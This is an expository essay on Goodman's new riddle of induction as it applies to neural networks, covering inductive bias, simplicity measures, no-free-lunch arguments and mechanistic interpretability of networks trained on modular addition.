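For inputs that take only two values, there is a rule that applies directly to the flipped cat-and-dog classifier. Code each input as 1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of them. With two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂,

in which x₁x₂ has degree 2, x₁ and x₂ have degree 1, and the constant has degree 0. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), by Abbe and colleagues, proves for three simplified kinds of network that training settles on the function that fits the data with as little weight as possible on high-degree products.

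Suppose that x₁ is 1 in every training example and the correct output is always x₂. The function x₁x₂ fits equally well, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. To find everything that fits, put x₁ = 1 in the formula:

(a + b) + (c + d)x₂ = x₂, so b = −a and d = 1 − c.

The weight on degree 2 is d², which is smallest when d = 0, so c = 1. The weight on degree 1 is then b² + 1, which is smallest when b = 0, so a = 0. This leaves only f = x₂. On an input with x₁ = −1, the network returns x₂, while the rival function would return −x₂.

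In this coding, exclusive "or" is multiplication. If x₁ is the pixel (1 for red, −1 for yellow) and x₂ is the animal, the flipped rule is x₁x₂. A network with a bias toward the lowest-degree function will classify yellow-pixel photographs by the animal.

The same thing happens with any number of inputs, as *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves. If the lowest-degree function that fits the training data depended on an input that was always 1 in training, we could replace that input with 1 in the formula. The outputs on the training data would stay the same, but some products would lose a factor and so have a lower degree. The original function would therefore not have been the lowest-degree one.

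The rule therefore always ignores inputs that never varied in training, which is a mistake if those inputs matter. Suppose the correct output is the product of six inputs, and the last two were always 1 in training. The lowest-degree solution is the product of the first four, which is wrong whenever exactly one of the last two is −1. This happens in half of all input combinations. Abbe and colleagues use this kind of bias to explain why networks that learn from short sequences can fail on longer ones. They also report that the bias can fade under other training conditions, so it reliably predicts extrapolation only for networks similar to those in the theorems.

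The learner's choice of rule depends on the coding here too. Suppose the data arrive as x₁ and p = x₁x₂, which loses no information because x₂ = x₁p. The flipped rule is now p, with degree 1, and the plain rule is x₁p, with degree 2. A learner with the same bias and the same photographs would choose the flipped rule. This is the symmetry between green and grue, and it affects several measures of simplicity besides degree.

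### Two rules for English questions

None of these theorems covers language, where researchers have to find the bias by experiment. To turn "The walrus can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. The rule could be to move the first auxiliary verb, which depends on word order, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause, which depends on the hierarchy of phrases. Both rules give the same question for simple sentences, but not for "The walrus that can swim will sleep". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the walrus that can swim sleep?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Can the walrus that swim will sleep?"

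Tom McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen used such pairs of rules in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020). They trained networks to turn statements into questions, leaving out every question on which the rules differ. The first word of a network's answer usually showed which rule it followed. In a second task, the networks changed past tense to present. They were trained only on sentences such as "The dogs near the cats slept", which becomes "The dogs near the cats sleep" whether the verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. They were then tested on sentences such as "The dogs near the cat slept", where agreement with the subject gives "sleep" and agreement with the nearest noun gives "sleeps".

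They trained each architecture from 100 random starts. Every design choice they varied affected which rule the networks followed, including choices with no obvious connection to grammar. Two popular kinds of recurrent network, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary, extrapolated differently although their designs are similar. Only networks whose connections followed the tree of phrases in the sentence consistently favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks. In an earlier study (2018), the same three researchers had found that networks adopted the hierarchical rule more often when verbs in the training sentences agreed with their subjects, which gives an extra clue to the structure.

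The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has no such tree. Jackson Petty and Robert Frank reported in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) that it favoured word order even more strongly than recurrent networks did. Shikhar Murty and colleagues then found in 2023 that transformers could come to follow the hierarchical rule if training went on long after their accuracy on ordinary test sentences had stopped improving. If training had ended at the usual point, they would have followed word order instead. Networks of medium depth learned the hierarchical rule better than very shallow or very deep ones.

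Kabir Ahuja and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the training objective in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024). Suppose a training example is a statement followed by its question. One objective penalises the network only for errors in the question,

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | earlier words), summed over the words of the question.

A language-modelling objective uses the same formula but also sums over the words of the statement. Across several artificial datasets, transformers trained with this objective consistently followed the hierarchical rule, while those trained with objectives of the first kind often did not. A likely reason is that a network that must also predict statements has to track which verb belongs to which noun, which the hierarchical rule requires.

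The choice of which errors to count therefore helps determine how a network handles a sentence about the walrus that can swim, even when networks are trained on the same sentences and do equally well on every familiar question. Knowing how a network was trained helps predict how it will extrapolate. Knowing only that it is a transformer is less informative, because which rule a transformer favours depends on the objective and the length of training. Any earlier training on other text adds its own bias.

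### Whether the bias deserves trust

The hierarchical rule is right because English speakers form questions that way. In an invented language where the first auxiliary always moves, the tree-shaped network would extrapolate wrongly, with the same bias and the same kind of evidence. So a bias can explain which rival projection a procedure yields without giving us a reason to believe that projection.

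Inductive bias also only partly fits the standard taken from entrenchment. Like entrenchment, it favors some hypotheses over others that fit the same evidence. But a bias belongs to a learning procedure together with a coding of the inputs, so recoding the inputs can reverse it, whereas Goodman's record of past projections belongs to a class of things however people describe it. A procedure also has a bias before anyone has used it, while a new predicate has no record except what it inherits.

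Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the most sceptical reading of the no-free-lunch theorems, that all learning algorithms are equally good. Algorithms perform equally well on average only because the theorems give every function the same probability. As other critics had pointed out, this amounts to assuming that examples provide no information about new cases, so it is unsurprising that no algorithm learns under that assumption. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers another distribution has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden is his, because he has given no reason for the uniform one. A weaker result still holds. For any algorithm that takes only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

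They also deny that most standard algorithms take only data. A person supplies a *model*, meaning a set of candidate functions, and the algorithm picks the one that fits best. Its justification is then relative to the model. If the model contains a finite number |F| of functions and there are n independent examples from one source, the expected error of the function picked exceeds that of the best function in the model by at most

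√(ln|F| / 2n).

For a million functions and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picked the worst-fitting function would have no such guarantee, so the two are not on a par.

This is a good answer to Wolpert but a poor one to Goodman. The bound applies to new inputs from the same source as the examples. The plain cat-and-dog rule and the flipped one both make no errors on red-pixel photographs, so if the model contains both, the method as Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe it breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule. The guarantee doesn't cover the choice between them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also concede that the method is hard to separate from the model in deep learning.

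Leaving the flipped rule out of the model might remove the tie, but that choice needs a reason. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) holds that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model is justified absolutely. In practice, the reasons for choosing a model come from beliefs about the subject. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg adapts an example from John Norton about crystals. A chemist who already believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can infer the form of other samples of a salt from a single sample. This belief plays the same role as Goodman's overhypothesis about metals did for gallium, and it too needs its own evidence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that asking for further reasons soon leads beyond machine learning to Hume's problem.

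Micah Goldblum and colleagues give a different reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that real data are very far from a uniform draw over all functions, because real problems mostly have regular structure, and that neural networks are biased towards that structure. As evidence, they show that networks designed for pictures can compress data from unrelated fields, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random. A simpler calculation also supports the claim about real data. If all labellings were equally probable, a two-class classifier would have a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, of labelling 100 new photographs correctly, but classifiers do this routinely.

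So the uniform assumption is false of the data people have collected. That does not help with the yellow pixel, because photographs labelled by the flipped rule would have been just as regular as long as every pixel was red. A defender can say that the flipped rule is a less orderly continuation, but that relies on a measure of order, which the coding can affect.

The remaining reply comes closest to entrenchment. Engineers keep the architectures that have worked, so the biases in use today have survived many trials. Cross-validation does this on a small scale. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that if someone trains m designs on half of n examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half, the chosen design's expected error exceeds that of the best design by at most √(ln m / n). For 1,000 designs and 10,000 examples, this is again about 2.6 percentage points. The field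 has in effect repeated this selection for decades on thousands of problems.

The engineers' record of designs differs from Goodman's record of past projections. A projection adds to a predicate's entrenchment even if it turns out false, while a design that fails its tests tends to disappear. The engineers' record looks like better evidence because it consists of successes, but most of the tests used data from the same source as the training examples. On red-pixel photographs, the altered cat-and-dog network would have done just as well as the ordinary one. The record favors the ordinary design only because engineers have used it and have never used the altered one. This is Goodman's criterion, and it depends on history in the same way.

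The engineers' record extends beyond familiar data where somebody has tried a design on inputs from a new source. Ordinary networks have been tried on data from new cameras and new hospitals, and on longer sums, with mixed results, and each trial could have counted against them. An engineer who expects a particular kind of change can look for past trials of that kind and give them more weight than any number of scores on familiar data. For a change that nobody has yet tried, such as the first yellow pixel, the record has no entries, and the engineer has to decide which of the earlier changes it resembles.

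## Ranking rival extrapolations by simplicity

When no past trial resembles a new input, many engineers fall back on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The plain cat-and-dog rule looks simpler than the flipped one, and "all emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are grue". Goodman's reply is that simplicity depends on the language, so people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would rank the two emerald hypotheses the other way round. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) restates this reply. Ranking rival projections by simplicity therefore requires either a measure that doesn't depend on the language or a reason to prefer one language.

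### Counting bits

The *minimum description length* principle makes simplicity exact by counting bits. It selects the hypothesis h with the smallest total

L(h) + L(D | h),

where L(h) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis and L(D | h) is the number it takes to state the data D to someone who already knows h. If every stone is either green or blue, a plain list of 1,000 colours takes 1,000 bits. "All emeralds are green" replaces the list with one short statement, and so does "all emeralds are grue". The second term is zero for both, so the choice depends entirely on L(h).

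In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff represented each hypothesis as a program for a general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. He gave a program p of |p| bits a prior weight of 2^(−|p|), the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin once per bit. The prior of a sequence of observations is the total weight of all programs that output it, so short programs contribute most.

Suppose the program for grue is 26 bits longer than the program for green, with 10 bits for the instruction to reverse the colours after a date and 16 bits to name one day in the next hundred years. Green then has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times the weight of grue. The 36,525 rivals, one for each possible day, together have only about 1/1,800 of green's weight. Until t, every new green emerald fits both programs, so the evidence does not change the ratio of their weights.

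The obvious objection is that the lengths depend on the machine. A basic result about program length, the *invariance theorem*, limits this dependence. If K_P(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on machine P, then for any two general-purpose machines P and Q there is a constant c such that

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run programs written for the other. If the shortest program for x has millions of bits, a constant of a few thousand hardly matters.

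The constant determines whether green or grue is simpler. From an ordinary machine U, we can build a machine V that runs every program as U does, then swaps "green" and "blue" in any prediction about a stone first examined after t. The program that predicts green on U predicts grue on V, and the program that predicts grue on U predicts green on V. On V, green is therefore 26 bits longer than grue. The theorem still holds, because a programmer can cancel the swap and compute on V everything that U can compute. But it allows program lengths on the two machines to differ by as many bits as separate the two hypotheses.

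Someone who relies on V will expect the first emerald examined after t to be blue, at odds of 67 million to one. If it is green, that observation refutes the grue hypothesis, and later predictions recover. The total error is limited, but it occurs on exactly the prediction that the riddle is about. Anyone can build a similar machine for any future date.

Like entrenchment, description length has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how a hypothesis is worded. A function's description length is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so it depends only on the function's extension and the machine that runs the program.

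### What a change of language cannot reverse

Aaronson concedes that computational complexity doesn't solve the riddle, but he distinguishes how fast the size of hypotheses grows with the learning problem from the constant overhead added by the choice of vocabulary. A language without "green" might make every description ten times longer, but it would not turn slow growth into exponential growth. He therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", where n is the size of the problem, and accepts that the choice of vocabulary could still matter for predicting the colour of emeralds.

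The small adding networks illustrate the distinction. A table of all sums of two eight-bit numbers has 65,536 entries of nine bits each, or 589,824 bits. For 16-bit numbers the table needs about 73 billion bits, while a program that adds digit by digit stays almost the same length. No ordinary change of vocabulary will make the table shorter than the program at that size. But a program for quus needs only one more clause than a program for addition, whatever the size of the numbers, and on a machine with quus built in it doesn't need even that. So a preference for short descriptions gives a robust reason to reject a network that has memorised its answers, but a much weaker reason to reject a rival that follows a different short rule.

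Aaronson notes one exception, for languages that differ in what they can express. Someone who had never learned differential equations and had to use a huge table of solutions would find Newton's mechanics as unwieldy as the old astronomy of epicycles. The difficulty would come from lacking the mathematics, not from an arbitrary choice of words.

### Counting features

Aaronson and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of input features on which a hypothesis depends. A hypothesis is *k-sparse* if it uses at most k of the n features. In their model of the emeralds there are two, the time t and the "emeraldness" e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The output is 1 for green and 0 for blue. With T as the date of the switch, the rivals are

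green: f(t, e) = e,
grue: f(t, e) = e if t < T, and 1 − e otherwise.

Green is 1-sparse and grue is not, because grue depends on both features.

Their theorem says when a sparse hypothesis that fits the training data will also be right elsewhere. It requires that the true rule f is itself k-sparse, and that the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ C · ((d + k log n) / ε) · log(1/(δε)).

Here C is a fixed constant and d is the *VC dimension* of the rules on k features, the largest number of inputs that such rules can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all the examples then has an error rate of at most ε. The term k log n accounts for not knowing which features matter, since there are at most nᵏ ways to choose them. For a rule that uses 10 of the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture, this term is only about 119, using natural logarithms.

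The guarantee extends to any new source of inputs that meets an overlap condition. Let A be the set of features used by f, h, or both, which has at most 2k members. The features in A must have the same joint distribution in the new source as in training, while all the others may change in any way. Whether f and h differ on an input depends only on the features in A, so they differ equally often in training and in the new source. If the distributions match only approximately, the weight ratio for A multiplies ε in the bound, and a ratio of 0.1 means that learning takes a little more than ten times as many examples.

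The theorem thus allows the date to change completely if neither rule uses it. It doesn't show that emeralds are green. If they were grue, the true rule would use the date, the overlap condition would fail, and the theorem would give no guarantee about h = e. A version for data that no allowed rule fits perfectly bounds the new error by opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest training error of any allowed rule and λ is the smallest sum of training error and new error that a single rule achieves. If half the stones are emeralds and the world is grue, λ is 1 for one-feature rules, so this bound also permits any error rate.

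The condition has to cover the features of h as well as those of f. Aaronson and colleagues show this with the flipped rule x ⊕ y, which goes wrong because of a feature that f ignores. The theorem excludes this h when k = 1 but allows it when k = 2. This matters for photographs, where no single pixel shows whether the animal is a cat. If the plain rule uses 5,000 pixels, the flipped rule uses at most 5,001, or at most 5,000 if the plain rule already uses the top-left pixel.

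### Changing the coordinates

Counting features also depends on how the data arrive, as with the picture stored as a and b or as their sum and difference. To deal with this, Aaronson and colleagues count directions instead. A *subspace junta* has the form

f(x) = g(Wx),

where W is a table of weights that reduces the n inputs to k weighted sums. The rule "use a" depends on one weighted sum in either coding, because a is half the total of p and q. The overlap condition now applies to the weighted sums that f and h use, so rotating the input has no effect.

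This invariance requires more examples. If g can make any fixed number of comparisons between polynomials and zero, the VC dimension is still finite, but the bound on it grows like k·n, whereas the earlier requirement grew like k log n. For 10 directions in the colour picture, kn is about 1.5 million. Some dependence on n is unavoidable, because even a straight boundary in n dimensions has a VC dimension of about n.

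The number of directions is also a poor measure of simplicity by itself. One example uses a single weighted sum and outputs whether its whole-number part is odd. With suitable weights, this rule can fit any labels on any number of points, because the digits of the weights can store the labels.

Grue gets through the same gap. Suppose people examine all the stones within 1,000 days, and let w = t + 1000e. The grue function is then 1 exactly when

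T ≤ w < T + 1000,

so it depends on a single direction, just as green does. What separates them is that green needs one threshold and grue needs two. The theorem remains true, since w includes the date and the dates after T were absent from training. But the number of directions no longer favours green.

A different recoding reverses the original count outright. Define

e′ = e if t < T, and e′ = 1 − e otherwise.

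The pair (t, e′) contains exactly the same information as (t, e).

| Hypothesis | Features it uses when the data are t and e | Features it uses when the data are t and e′ |
|---|---|---|
| Green | e | t and e′ |
| Grue | t and e | e′ |

A learner that prefers 1-sparse hypotheses will learn grue from the recoded data. Making the learner invariant under rotation does not prevent this, because e′ is not a weighted sum of t and e. Much like Goodman's "emeruby", e′ marks emeralds before T and sapphires after it. Going from a sapphire to an emerald therefore raises e′ by 1 before T and lowers it by 1 afterwards, whereas it changes a weighted sum by the same amount at any date.

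Aaronson and colleagues exclude e′ by assuming that the world reaches us through distinguished features, such as what we see and what we hear. This is plausible for emeralds, but it settles the choice of vocabulary before we compare extrapolations for simplicity. Goodman would have asked why e is the distinguished feature, and he would have answered that people have projected "emerald" and not its rival.

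### Income in California and Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using data from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2024. They trained on California and tested on Texas, keeping only people in California's 30 most common occupations, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. Each person had 711 numerical features, 287 from the standard set for predicting income and the rest from other tasks.

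The experiment used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability. A penalty on the sizes of the weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer features in use. The experiment covered 17 penalty strengths, each with five random splits of the Californian data. The table gives some of the averages. Accuracy is balanced, so high and low earners count equally.

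| Features in use | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 features do equally well on new data from California but differ by more than nine points on data from Texas. The denser models also use features whose distributions differ more between the two states, which fits the theorem's emphasis on overlap.

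As its designers say, the experiment doesn't test the theorem. They compared the states one feature at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. They report only an association between sparsity and accuracy in Texas, based on one pair of states and a model far simpler than a neural network. Their figures also show that the best level of sparsity for Texas could be found only with Texan data. Accuracy in California peaked at 449 features, though choosing that model would have lowered accuracy in Texas by only 0.6 points.

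### Simplicity and measurement

Something outside the hypotheses has to fix the basic features, and Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, proposes that measurement does. He first shows why simply counting assumptions doesn't measure simplicity. Two laws A = 0 and B = 0 are equivalent to the single law A² + B² = 0. Anyone can likewise combine all the laws of a theory, however contrived, into one quantity, call it Ξ, and write the theory as Ξ = 0. He thinks program length fails for the same reason, because it depends on the language and a suitable choice of machine supports any conclusion.

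The trick is vulnerable because Ξ also has to be measurable. Scorzato postulates that a single direct measurement returns a central value and a *convex* region of error, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A single thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C, but it can't be "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".

Suppose someone measures the colour of an emerald very close to t, with some uncertainty about both the wavelength and the time. In terms of colour and time, the region of error is one rectangle around green. In terms of grue and time, the same region splits in two, because the stone is grue if the moment was before t and bleen if it was after. The instruments measured colour and time, and the value for grue is derived from them. Drawing one large box around both pieces loses accuracy, and keeping only one piece claims more precision than the instruments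 have. A detector that measured grue directly with the same precision would need new physical quantities, which the theory would have to include as extra assumptions.

Scorzato then defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only logically equivalent formulations that make the same quantities measurable with the same precision. This generally excludes Ξ = 0. A theory is ruled out if another is at least as accurate and at least as concise, and strictly better in one of these respects. The green and grue hypotheses are equally accurate before t, and grue is ruled out because its shortest formulation is longer.

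The proposal also gives Aaronson and colleagues a reason to prefer e to e′. If a clock's reading is uncertain near T, a stone can definitely be an emerald while e′ could be either 0 or 1. This fact about objects and instruments breaks the symmetry between the two vocabularies, as the glove does in Norton's argument.

Scorzato's argument for cases away from the boundary relies on what people record. His example is a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters must assume that people rarely lie, except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. They could hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone else and asserting that Ξ-people rarely lie. But every survey would then have to ask whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld, which surveys don't do. Similarly, nobody can tell whether a green stone in a drawer is grue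 if its owner did not record when it was first examined.

He criticizes entrenchment, arguing that it is unclear how to count past uses and that an old theory with many patches would beat a new and simple one. But he grants that successful theories leave a legacy, because they determine which features people go on recording. For a dataset, this comes close to entrenchment, since engineers train networks on the quantities that earlier users found worth recording.

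Scorzato's proposal has two limits. The first is that he treats conciseness as a working assumption, without claiming that concise theories are more likely to be true. He tests it by asking whether it reproduces choices on which scientists agree, which is Goodman's standard of justification. The second is that a network receives exact digits with no region of error around them. Someone has to trace the digits back to the camera to decide whether a feature such as "the top-left pixel is yellow" is directly measurable, and different theories can treat different quantities as direct. If the boundary has no uncertain zone, as when one camera model replaces another, the split near t never arises, so the case against the rival depends on what the records contain.

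### Whether networks favour simple functions

A network is biased toward some functions over others, whichever measure of simplicity its owner prefers. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported that networks with random weights are far more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2025) tested whether this bias explains why trained networks do well on new inputs.

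They used functions of seven binary inputs. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. To measure the complexity K of a function, they wrote its 128 outputs in a fixed order and applied a method from data compression that gives low values to repetitive strings. They then drew weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions the network computed. For ordinary networks, the probability P(f) of getting a function f falls exponentially with its complexity,

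P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

with a and b constant. This resembles Solomonoff's prior, with the network in place of the reference machine.

The strength of the bias matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using tanh units and drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. The network still gave its simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but complicated functions were so numerous that they were more probable in total.

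Both kinds of network trained on 64 of the inputs and were tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. The network with the strong bias made far fewer errors than the one with the weak bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated. Averaged over all targets, they would do equally badly, by the no-free-lunch theorems, so the strong bias helps only because the functions people want networks to learn are usually simple.

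As with green and grue, data that two rival functions fit equally well don't change their relative probabilities, which here the architecture has set. This account describes picking random weights until some fit the data, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, cites evidence that on many datasets and architectures the two procedures have, to a first approximation, similar probabilities of reaching a given function.

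Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, looked at much larger networks. They estimate the probability that randomly drawn weights fall in the region around a trained network where behavior is almost the same, and they treat the negative logarithm of this probability as a description length. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which gives a description length of roughly 1.2 billion bits.

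To compare rivals, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the usual way, and a second "poisoned" copy with an extra loss term that rewarded errors on a set of held-out pictures. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one generalised worse. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but smaller from about 30,000 steps to the end. Scherlis and Belrose could detect the difference in volume using only training pictures on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. Someone who could do this reliably would have some evidence about how a network extrapolates before finding any input on which it and a rival disagree.

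The volume estimates are rough. The method picks a random direction in the space of weights and searches outwards until the behaviour changes too much. The region where the behaviour stays similar is extremely thin in most directions and long in a few, so random directions usually miss the long ones, and the raw estimate is very probably millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, but they do not know how accurate the corrected estimates are. They also think real training probably does not pick solutions strictly in proportion to this kind of volume, and they endorse only weaker versions of the idea.

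Even a ranking by exact volumes would depend on language. Every setting of the weights that computes the plain rule in the ordinary cat-and-dog network computes the flipped rule in the altered one. The flipped rule therefore has the same probability and, measured on red-pixel photographs, the same volume in the altered network as the plain rule has in the ordinary one. The altered network is a physical counterpart of the machine V.

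### Where the bias is missing or misleads

A network can lack a preference for simple functions even without an added grue-like step. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues examined untrained networks and concluded that simplicity bias is not inherent in neural networks but comes from particular components, such as ReLU units, connections that skip layers, and steps that rescale values between layers. With other components, they could build networks biased towards almost any level of complexity. Scherlis and Belrose cite the work as support for simplicity bias, which it is for the usual designs, but it also shows that the bias depends on the designers' choices.

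In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues went on to ask when a bias toward simple functions helps. They searched for the best replacement for the ReLU unit on each task. For image classification, the search found units almost identical to those already in use. It found better-performing units that favour more complicated functions for tables of data, some tasks that require numerical predictions, and small arithmetic problems that networks learn only after very long training.

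Simplicity bias is most harmful when the training data allow a shortcut. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2022), Teney and colleagues built images from four tiles: a handwritten digit, a piece of clothing, a house number, and a photograph of an animal or vehicle. In training, any one tile was enough to determine the label, so there were four rival projections. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to use the digit, the simplest of the four, and did about as well as guessing when only another tile indicated the label. Teney and colleagues also trained many networks at once with a penalty for relying on the same parts of the image, and some of these learned to use the other tiles.

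*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes a rule that opposes Occam's razor for hard problems. Vision took evolution millions of years and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial solution is unlikely to be a real one. If a very small network solves such a task, even on held-out data, it has probably found a shortcut that will fail under different conditions. Engineers can therefore train a small network first to detect shortcuts, then give less weight to the examples it solves easily when they train a larger one.

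The simpler rule is the one people want in the yellow pixel example, but it was the wrong one for the skin-cancer classifiers that relied on surgeons' ink. A doctor would have known that a diagnosis can't be as easy as looking for ink. Engineers need a view of how simple the right answer ought to be before they can use simplicity to choose between rivals. That view comes from knowledge of the subject, and two people with different views can apply the same measure to the same two networks and trust different ones.

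## Reading the extrapolation from the mechanism

Anyone who has a trained network can examine its weights as well as its outputs. Its outputs on red-pixel photographs fit both cat-and-dog rules, but the network computes them in definite steps. This suggests that the network's rule is the one those steps carry out. Someone who worked out the steps could then tell how the network extrapolates without first thinking of the right new input to test.

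Anyone who reads the code of the altered cat-and-dog network will easily find the final step that reverses the score, because an engineer wrote it by hand. Training leaves only tables of numbers, and *mechanistic interpretability* is the field that tries to recover the steps from them.

### Addition modulo 113

Much of this work uses modular addition. Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers run from 0 to 112, which makes 113² = 12,769 pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,939. A function can give any of 113 answers to each test pair, so 113⁸˒⁹³⁹ functions, or about 10¹⁸˒³⁵², fit the training pairs perfectly.

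The network computed at least two of these functions during a single training run. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, which means it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 training steps, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. The early and late networks are rival projections, because they agree on the training pairs and differ on most others.

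Nanda and colleagues worked out what the late network does. It first turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the points for a and b with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb),

which add the two angles. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

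cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish it reliably from the correct answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network therefore adds the scores for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than any other. None of these steps depends on whether a pair was in the training set, so the algorithm gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs.

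Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the numbers inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as a or b increased. They then found that a weighted sum of the formula's five cosine scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with formulas built from sines and cosines, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change.

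The most direct test was *ablation*, which means removing part of a network's computation and measuring how the loss changes. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten internal signals that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Four more training runs with other random seeds produced the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from run to run.

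The analysis also revealed the shift from memorisation to the trigonometric algorithm before the test scores did. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 steps, the loss stayed flat on both the training and the test pairs, while removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs. The network was therefore relying more on the trigonometric algorithm, even for answers it had memorised. Test accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the remaining memorised answers.

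Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to remove because they had studied the finished network. They report broadly similar curves without this knowledge, from a version that tries all 56 possible frequencies and takes the worst loss, but they still could not predict when the jump would come. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) conjectures that, for modular addition, only the memorising and the trigonometric families of circuits matter to the loss. If so, an engineer who wants to know how such a network extrapolates has to tell apart two kinds of mechanism, which is far easier than choosing among 10¹⁸˒³⁵² functions.

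### The clock and the pizza

Different mechanisms can also compute the same function. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm above the "clock", because it adds angles the way an hour hand does when it moves three hours on from 10 and reaches 1. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some seemed to use a different algorithm, which they named the "pizza".

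A pizza network also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them,

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

For a fixed answer, all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each answer therefore owns two opposite slices of the disc, and the network has to find which pair of slices the midpoint falls in. The score for answer c is

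|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor is zero when the two points are exactly opposite. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two points are exactly opposite, but some come close.

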